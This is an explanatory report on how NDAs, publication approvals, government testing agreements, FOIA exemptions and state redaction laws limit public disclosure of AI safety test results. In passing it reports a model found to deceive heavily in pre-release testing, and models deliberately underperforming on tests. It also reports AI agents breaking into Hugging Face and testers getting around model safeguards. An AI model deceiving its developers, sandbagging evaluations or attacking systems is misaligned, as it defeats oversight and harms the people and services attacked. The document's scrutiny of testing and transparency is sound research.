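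In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it did use would have to let signatories raise those concerns and disclose that the clause existed.

OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy of 2024, describes internal reporting channels, including an anonymous hotline, and affirms that employees may make legally protected reports to government agencies despite their confidentiality agreements. It does not give them a general right to share confidential information with journalists or outside researchers.

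The two promises would give different protections to an employee who has seen an alarming test result. Under OpenAI's policy, she can take the result itself to a government agency if the law protects the report. Anthropic's promise lets her publicly criticize how the company is handling a danger, but does not by itself free her to reveal the result. It also covers only "safety" concerns, and people can disagree about what counts. Liguori, for example, objected to a company's military customers, which an employer might call a political complaint.

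Meta and xAI have done less to loosen their terms. In March 2025, Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause in the 2017 severance agreement of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, by persuading an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting her critical memoir. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 states that staff have whistleblower protection if they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, a standard that many worrying test results would not meet.

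An episode at xAI shows how broadly an employer can interpret a confidentiality clause. In February 2025 an engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, posted his personal ranking of AI models for coding and placed xAI's forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He resigned after the company, by his account, told him to delete the post or lose his job because the existence of Grok 3 was confidential. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, had already discussed the model in public.

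### What invited testers sign

An outside evaluator usually wants something only the developer can provide, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or the reasoning a model writes before answering. The developer can set conditions in return. The conditions below are common, although the wording varies and one contract may contain several.

| Term | What the tester may not do | Why the developer wants it |
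|---|---|---|
| NDA | Reveal what the developer shared for the test | The tester may learn training methods, launch plans or unfixed flaws |
| Review before publication | Publish until the developer has read the draft | The developer can catch secrets, dangerous details and mistakes |
| Approval before publication | Publish anything that the developer rejects | The developer need not rely on the tester's judgement about what is sensitive |
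| Embargo | Publish before an agreed date, often the model's release | Rivals do not learn about the launch, and engineers have time to fix problems |

A right of review lets the company comment on an evaluator's draft report, but the evaluator can reject comments that would mislead readers. If the company has a right of approval, it can stop the report from being published. The two rights can look alike in a contract because both require the evaluator to send the company a draft.

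METR is a non-profit that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that none of the other reports on its website had required this approval.

METR got more information than usual in exchange. OpenAI let it read some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model, which helped METR judge whether the test results could be trusted. For example, a model's reasoning may reveal that it did badly on a test deliberately. An evaluator who insisted on complete freedom to publish might have received only the model's answers, so the agreement may have improved the evaluation while giving OpenAI power over the report.

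OpenAI's lawyers could check whether the draft revealed trade secrets. The communications team's role is harder to defend, because its ordinary job is to protect the company's reputation. METR warned readers about that influence, but readers still could not know whether OpenAI would have blocked a more damaging report. Contracts could reduce the problem by limiting the company's objections to listed grounds, such as security, and allowing the evaluator to disclose when the company has objected.

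Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings from outside testers. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users or developers, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic included this advice in the report it released with the finished model. But Anthropic could also tell readers that it had since worked on the problem, and a company might find it harder to publish such advice about a model it was about to sell.

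Embargoes have a simpler justification. A tester who announces a flaw before the developer has fixed it may help attackers, and a company can reasonably forbid contractors to reveal its launch date. But an embargo that lasts until release also prevents outsiders from using the findings to argue for a delay. If the findings reveal a serious danger, publishing them may be most useful before customers get the model. The developer could let the tester inform a regulator during the embargo while withholding the details from everyone else.

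These terms would affect what an outside evaluator could publish about Ruth's employer. Suppose an evaluator repeats the hacking test and also gets about 35 per cent, when the company has published 12. If the evaluator only had to submit its draft for review, it could remove the test prompts and publish the score. If the company had a right of approval, it could block the score as well, and a strict NDA might stop the evaluator from revealing that the score had been blocked. Readers would still see 12 per cent and might even read that an independent organisation had tested the model.

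Even a generous contract leaves the evaluator dependent on the developer. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to run its next test. The developer's staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator, as Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI illustrates.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

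Confidentiality terms can also conceal who paid for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems that specialists wrote to measure what models could do. Epoch did not say that OpenAI had funded the project or had access to most of the problems and solutions.

Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned only then who the sponsor was. The following month, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

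OpenAI may have wanted secrecy because rivals could have guessed from the contract that it expected a large advance in mathematics. That would justify a delay, and the restriction ended around the time of the launch. But the mathematicians had to decide whether to contribute without knowing whom they were helping. Some might have refused to work for an AI company or asked for more money.

The secrecy also damaged confidence in the score. A company that holds the answers to a test could train its model on them. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do so, and that Epoch had held back a set of problems for independent checks. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But the public could not weigh these assurances until Epoch was free to disclose the arrangement, and outsiders cannot easily verify an unwritten promise.

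FrontierMath measured mathematical ability, so the episode did not hide a known danger. The same clause in a contract for a safety test would do more harm. A regulator might rely on a low score for weapons knowledge without knowing that the developer had paid for the questions and seen them in advance. An evaluator can avoid this by refusing any term that bars it from disclosing its funding or the developer's access to the test. Once the product is on sale, neither fact would help a competitor build a model, whereas a training method would.

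### Testers without a special contract

Researchers can avoid NDAs and rights of approval by testing a product that anyone can use, but they still have to accept its terms of service. These commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, extracting a model's inner workings or generating prohibited material. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help make a weapon may therefore have to break the terms.

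The company has good reasons for these rules. It cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal when both make the same request, and it needs to be able to close accounts quickly. The terms also stop competitors from copying a model by collecting its answers in bulk. But the company could use the same powers against a researcher whose findings embarrass it. Even without a lawsuit, suspending an account can end a study halfway through, and fear of suspension may lead researchers to choose safer subjects.

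*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked companies to make two commitments. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who did safety research in good faith, provided they protected users' privacy and reported vulnerabilities responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. More than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

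Criminals could pose as researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, so that the company would not have to admit everyone but could not exclude its critics. A company could also judge people by their conduct. Someone who reported a flaw privately and waited for the company to fix it would have a much better claim to protection than someone who sold the information. People could still disagree about how to apply these rules, so an independent appeal would be important when a company accused a critic of bad faith.

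Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for conventional security bugs. AI companies had adopted some of those promises by 2024, but the promises often did not cover research on harmful answers, bias or other failures that do not involve breaking into a computer. A hacker who found a way to steal chat records might therefore have had clearer protection than a researcher who found that the chatbot gave advice on poisoning people.

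Supporters of AI research have also asked the US government for an exemption from the federal copyright law that restricts bypassing technical locks. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption would not change. Companies therefore still decide whether to allow the research, unless legislators intervene.

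A safe harbour for users would not release invited evaluators from their NDAs or give anyone access to unreleased models. The British and American governments have their own agreements with developers to test some models before release.

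## What do governments' testing agreements with AI companies keep from the public?

Since 2024 the American and British governments have tested some AI models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that few private evaluators have. They also have their own secrecy rules, so a result can stay hidden even when the company would not object to publishing it.

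### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

A small office in NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the American tests. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the relevant documents call it CAISI.

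In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models before and after release, study their risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not include the memoranda's confidentiality terms or a commitment to publish the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

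The memoranda allowed some publication. Late in 2024, the American office and its British counterpart published joint reports on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, each after the model's release. But the public does not know whether the companies had a right to approve the reports or only to comment on them.

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has published reports on far fewer. Part of the gap has innocent explanations, since a report on an unreleased model would reveal the developer's plans, and some tests may have found nothing of interest. Outsiders can't tell how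 many of the unpublished evaluations found something serious.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Such a version would be more useful to a thief than the public product, which is a good reason to keep secret where the government stores it and who can use it, but a weaker reason to withhold the test results. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

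The Commerce Department then removed its announcement of the May agreements. The link first returned an error and later redirected to CAISI's website, which did not describe the testing arrangement, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal to Reuters. The deletion did not mean the testing had stopped, and it hid little in the end because NIST's website carries the announcement.

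### The reported halt to public evaluations

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause would last while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Two members of Congress later asked the administration about the halt, but both cited press reports and neither produced the instruction.

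Later evidence mostly supports the Journal's account. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that the White House did not answer specific questions about the office. But the halt was not complete, since the office's NIST web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Anyone can download that model, so CAISI could test it without an agreement with Z.ai.

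Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that CAISI keep publishing its findings "to the extent possible", which would leave room to withhold dangerous details. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also accepted much of the security case. He worried about adversaries stealing American technology, and he wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, to be involved in testing.

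Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, objected in August that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. Khanna (2026) also asked the Commerce Department to justify removing the documents about the testing agreements and blocking the assessment reports. If he was right about the findings on Chinese models, fear of exposing American companies' secrets cannot fully explain why publication stopped.

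The November report also raised concerns about CAISI's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political appointees might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection could bring the office more influence and money. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Publishing test results would help outsiders judge which side is right by letting them compare the government's findings with the developers' statements about the same models.

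### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also withholds much of what it learns. In early 2024, it said it would keep its testing methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only some results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. Its first results, published in May 2024, identified the five tested models only by colour. Readers could learn that some models answered expert-level chemistry questions well, but not which companies had made them.

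The institute became more open after that. It named the models in its joint reports with the Americans in late 2024. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined results from more than 30 models, mostly to describe trends rather than rank products. The institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. In 2026 it was still publishing results on named American models, although CAISI had reportedly stopped.

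The British government has also published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are broad statements of cooperation without legal force, and they leave out the detailed terms on which the institute receives a model. British testers too depend on the companies' goodwill, since no law obliges a developer to hand over a model before release, and that might make them hesitate to publish harsh findings. Still, the British reports are evidence that a government can publish findings about dangerous abilities without revealing its test questions, and that American developers will tolerate it.

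### The order of 2 June 2026

The executive order that reportedly prompted the halt created a new system for government testing. It directed several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, to develop a classified process within 60 days for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. By the same deadline, they were to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to the most capable models.

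*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls these "covered frontier models" but does not define them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model. The order makes this access conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements".

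In context, those words mainly protect the companies. A developer that hands over an unreleased model wants assurance that officials will not leak it, copy it or use it for other purposes. But the order does not define "confidentiality" or "nondisclosure", specify who must sign anything, or set any penalty. It also leaves unclear whether the requirements cover only what the company provides or also what the government finds. If they cover both, the government might have promised a developer not to reveal that its model was dangerous.

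Classification restricts disclosure separately from any such promise. Officials may share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model had crossed the government's threshold but not be free to explain the finding to customers.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, leading the company to suspend worldwide access to its two most advanced models within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A developer that remembers this episode may not feel free to decline a voluntary review or reject its secrecy terms.

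### What is known of the framework

The White House said in early August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the document with a larger group of companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported unhappiness among smaller developers, who had not seen the rules that might one day apply to them.

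Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed at the White House meetings. The framework covers closed models, which the public can use but not download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The people briefed said it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could access it and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

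If the account is accurate, much of the framework consists of security precautions that would reassure the public. Other parts would be more contentious, such as how the government chooses the trusted partners, since a company on that list can use a powerful new model before its competitors can. The leaks do not show whether either the government or the developer must keep the other's findings confidential.

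### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, subject to numbered exemptions. On 7 August it wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

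Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software flaws. The group also asked the agencies to reply quickly, arguing that the public urgently needed the records. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a reply on the usual timetable might describe decisions officials had already made.

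The cyber director's office replied on 17 August without agreeing to hurry or giving a date. Protect Democracy (2026) said in a declaration to the court that it had treated this reply as a refusal and appealed the next day. It sued all four agencies on 1 September and asked the court to order them to reply faster.

The science office soon produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus published images of the first 20. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), he could identify two officials who had taken part in the discussions but little else.

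On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms that AI companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. Narrowing a request usually makes it easier for an agency to search and reply, but the agency can still claim exemptions.

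On 30 October, the cyber director's office replied on behalf of all four agencies, withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. It sent a Vaughn index with its letter, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the index.

| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
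|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute forbids release), 5 (privileged government communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026, offered as the record of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (trade secrets and confidential business information) |

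The government therefore used the trade secret exemption only for the messages about trusted partners. It did not claim that the framework was anyone's trade secret. The index also listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms, although the narrowed request had asked for them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite the September agreement. As of early November, there was no reported court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

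### How strong are the grounds for withholding it?

The claim that the framework is classified is surprising, given what officials had said before. The June order required a classified benchmarking process but not a classified framework. In August a White House official, explaining why the administration would not release the framework, acknowledged that some things were unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October the cyber director's office was writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

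Both statements could be true. The August official may have been speaking loosely, or the seven pages may repeat parts of the classified benchmark. The government can also classify a document after someone requests it, if a senior official takes part in the decision and reviews that particular document. But the Department of Justice's own guide to Exemption 1 explains that the information must be properly classified, not merely eligible for classification. The executive order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Judges can check by examining a document in private, though they usually defer to the government on national security.

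The government relied for Exemption 3 on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps secret the warnings about cyberattacks and the defensive measures that companies share with the government. It is not obvious why the law would cover rules that officials wrote for companies.

Exemption 5, which protects frank discussion inside the government, fits the draft executive order better than the framework. Courts have long held that an agency cannot use the privilege for internal deliberation to hide a policy it has adopted, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Officials had also shown it to AI companies, outside the government. The government's better argument is the separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents, but the government would have to show that the framework was closely enough connected to advice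 for the president.

Protect Democracy maintains that it never asked for classified information. Its complaint said it was not seeking the benchmarks and thresholds, only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company excluded from the trusted partners cannot find out why. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that the administration has a record of using its regulatory powers to play companies off against each other. Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect, although none of the released material is evidence that it has happened here.

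The group also argues that secrecy makes safety work harder. Within about six weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Other developers could start fixing the same weakness, but they could not find out whether the government's review tests for it.

There are real security reasons for keeping some details confidential. An adversary who knew the threshold for a "covered" model could judge which American models were worth stealing, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Hackers who knew the names of the trusted partners would know where else to look for a copy. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems itself creates a target. *Declaration of Justin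 Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites an argument that public, trusted testing standards are worth the risk of informing adversaries. That argument is more convincing for the testing procedures than for the test questions.

FOIA allows this distinction, because an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government could black out the thresholds and the storage arrangements and release, for example, the rules on who may see the results. But it told Protect Democracy that it could not separate any part. That claim is hard to accept for a document of rules that several companies have read, unless nearly every sentence contains a secret.

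### How Exemption 4 widened in 2019

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with "commercial or financial information" that the government obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, defines a trade secret narrowly, as something used in making a product. A training method would fit that definition, but most safety information would have to count as confidential commercial information to be exempt. Whether the government can withhold it under Exemption 4 therefore depends largely on what "confidential" means.

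For 45 years courts followed a test that the Washington appeals court set in 1974. If a company had to provide the information, the government could generally withhold it only if disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop in the country received from food stamps. The lower courts ordered disclosure because releasing the figures would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that "confidential" ordinarily means private or secret, and that Congress had not written the exemption to require harm.

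Under *Argus Leader*, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that agencies would otherwise withhold information for "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

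This standard is easier for an AI company to meet than the three-part test for a trade secret. The company must show only that the result of a failed safety test is commercial information and that it normally keeps such results private. It need not prove that the result has independent economic value. Testing agreements that promise confidentiality provide the assurance. Agencies also invite companies to mark the information they consider confidential. The cyber director's office included a procedure for this in its first proposed FOIA rules, which PolicyRisk's *Cyber Director Outlines Basic FOIA and Privacy Rules* (2026) summarises.

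FOIA still limits what agencies can withhold. Since 2016 it has required them to release even exempt information unless they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law forbids release. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York interpreted this to require foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which restored part of the requirement that *Argus Leader* had removed. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release could hurt a business.

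The exemption also applies only to information the government obtained from someone else. In 2010 the New York court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks. The Fed had argued that the details came from the borrowers, but the court held that the Fed's own decision to lend was not information obtained from them. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about the trusted partners, though the New York ruling does not bind a judge in Washington. According to the index, the partners' names derive from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, but the decision to approve them was at least partly the government's.

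Ruth's employer published a hacking score of 12 per cent when the true figure was 35. It could give CAISI the true score in confidence and still keep it from the public, because the government could probably withhold it under Exemption 4. If CAISI ran the test itself and got 35, the exemption would be harder to apply, because the government would have produced the number. The email in which two executives chose the false figure might not count as commercial information, however much its release would harm the company.

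### Officials can go to prison for disclosure

FOIA's exemptions permit secrecy without requiring it, so an agency may usually release an exempt record. But under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), an official who discloses business information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and a fine, and must be dismissed.

The Trade Secrets Act covers more than trade secrets. It also protects information about a company's finances and its "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus." The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has held that the act covers at least as much information as Exemption 4. *Argus Leader* broadened what counts as confidential under that exemption, so it may also have widened what officials must not reveal, although neither the newspaper nor the shops had asked the court to decide that.

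Prosecutions under the act are rare, but companies can also use it to prevent disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue directly under section 1905, but can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information in breach of it. A developer that learned of a plan to publish its test data could therefore sue before publication. The act does not apply to disclosures that another law authorises, so Congress could require CAISI to publish its results without exposing its staff to prosecution.

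### The government's standard contracts

Published templates give some idea of what an agreement with CAISI may contain, although the actual agreements could differ. Federal laboratories often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. NIST used this kind of contract for an AI safety consortium it set up in 2024.

The law on CRADAs treats information supplied by a company differently from the results of the research. The laboratory must not disclose the company's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. For up to five years, it may also withhold results of the joint work that would have been confidential if the company had supplied them. This would fill the gap in Exemption 4. CAISI's own finding that a model scored 35 could stay secret for five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

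The Department of Energy, whose laboratories have tested AI models for nuclear dangers, publishes a model cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that defines two kinds of restricted information. "Proprietary Information" is information that a company developed at its own expense and marked as proprietary, if it is a trade secret or would fall under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. "Protected CRADA Information" is information that the project generates and a party marks as protected. The marking requirement is an improvement on employment contracts that cover everything non-public, because a tester can see from a document whether it is restricted. Neither definition has an exception for evidence that a product is dangerous. A government scientist who discloses restricted information has more to fear from prosecution under section 1905 of the federal criminal code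 than from a claim for breach of contract.

When testing involves classified information, anyone who gets access to it, including a company's employee, must sign Standard Form 312, a stricter government non-disclosure agreement. It covers unmarked and spoken information as well as marked papers, and it lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. Signers who break it can lose their security clearance, their job and any money earned from the disclosure, and can be prosecuted under laws that carry sentences of ten years or more. The form preserves certain legal rights to report wrongdoing, and separate rules protect contractors' employees who do so.

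A CAISI scientist deciding whether to release a test result therefore risks more by disclosing too much than too little. FOIA has a procedure for disciplining officials who arbitrarily withhold records, but it is hardly ever used.

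## What may companies black out of the safety documents the law makes them publish?

Three laws require, or will soon require, frontier developers to publish safety information: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three let companies protect trade secrets, and they differ mainly in who, if anyone, sees the withheld parts. A separate California law on training data has no exception for trade secrets, and xAI is asking the courts to block it.

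### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A well-funded laboratory with less revenue could therefore release a very capable model and publish little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company.

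A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Many developers already issue a "system card" with each model, which counts as the report under the act if it contains the required information.

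The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A test showing that a chatbot encourages users to harm themselves would probably fall outside the definition.

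A company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

### Permitted redactions

A developer may redact a published document where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The list does not include embarrassment, fear of a lawsuit or an ordinary contract, so a company could not justify a redaction just by pointing to an NDA.

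SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a testing agreement with CAISI barred a company from revealing a finding, the company could argue that the agreement overrides California's law. The agreements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has this effect.

In the published version, a company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It might write that it had removed two paragraphs on how it detects attempts to steal a model, because they would help a thief. If even the description would reveal sensitive information, the company may write less. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

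These rules matter less than they seem to, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, which the company writes itself. If the company leaves out an awkward result, it probably hasn't made a "redaction" and so doesn't have to tell readers that something is missing.

The main check on omissions is the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, since a summary can mislead by leaving something out. But the ban does not cover statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and an outsider could not complain about a missing result without first learning of it.

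### Who can check a trade secret claim?

No official routinely checks whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret. SB 53 does not require companies to give the state the unredacted text, and it has no procedure for challenging a redaction.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. He could argue that a document with unnecessary redactions is not the "compliant document" the act requires. He could probably obtain the full text through his ordinary investigative powers, and a court could then decide whether the redacted text met the definition of a trade secret. But he would need a reason to investigate, and in the published document he would see only the company's own description of what it removed. An employee who had read the full text could alert him, and SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect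 some staff who do.

Californians cannot use a public records request to see what companies report to the state in confidence. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, along with the summaries on internal use and reports from protected employees. This exemption is broader than FOIA's trade secret exemption because it covers the whole report, whatever it contains.

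The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is persuasive while a flaw can still be exploited, but less so once the company has fixed it, and the exemption has no end date. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, which may show how many incidents occurred without identifying the companies involved.

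The annual count may also be low, because few events qualify. An incident generally counts only if someone is injured or dies, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. An incident can also count without such harm if a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was injured, as far as the public knows, so OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under this law.

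### Publishing a score without the prompts

A company can publish a useful test result without the prompts that produced it. If Ruth's employer decided to report her hacking test honestly, it could state in its transparency report that the model tried to break into a simulated company network 200 times, without human help and with its safeguards off, and succeeded 70 times, or 35 per cent. It could add that the previous model succeeded 18 times, or 9 per cent.

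The full version of the report has an appendix with the test prompts and a plan of the network. The company blacks out the appendix and puts a note in its place: "We have removed 40 test prompts and a network plan. Attackers could reuse them, and developers could train models to pass the test." As SB 53 requires, the note describes what was removed and gives a justification, here based on public safety and trade secrets. The company keeps the unredacted appendix for five years.

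Readers can now see that the model is much better at hacking than the last one, and a customer can decide whether to strengthen its defences. They still can't tell whether the simulated network was unrealistically easy to enter. SB 53 doesn't require it, but the company could help by describing the network's defences in general terms, publishing a few prompts it no longer uses, and publishing a cryptographic hash of the appendix. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so an investigator who later obtained the prompts could use it to confirm that they were the originals.

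The company's actual report, which gave 12 per cent, would be hard to defend. If that was the score with the safeguards on, the executives might argue that they had published it in good faith, but their argument would be much stronger if the report had mentioned the safeguards.

### New York's weaker final version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The act has the same size thresholds as SB 53 and almost the same redaction clause, including the duty to justify redactions and the five-year retention period.

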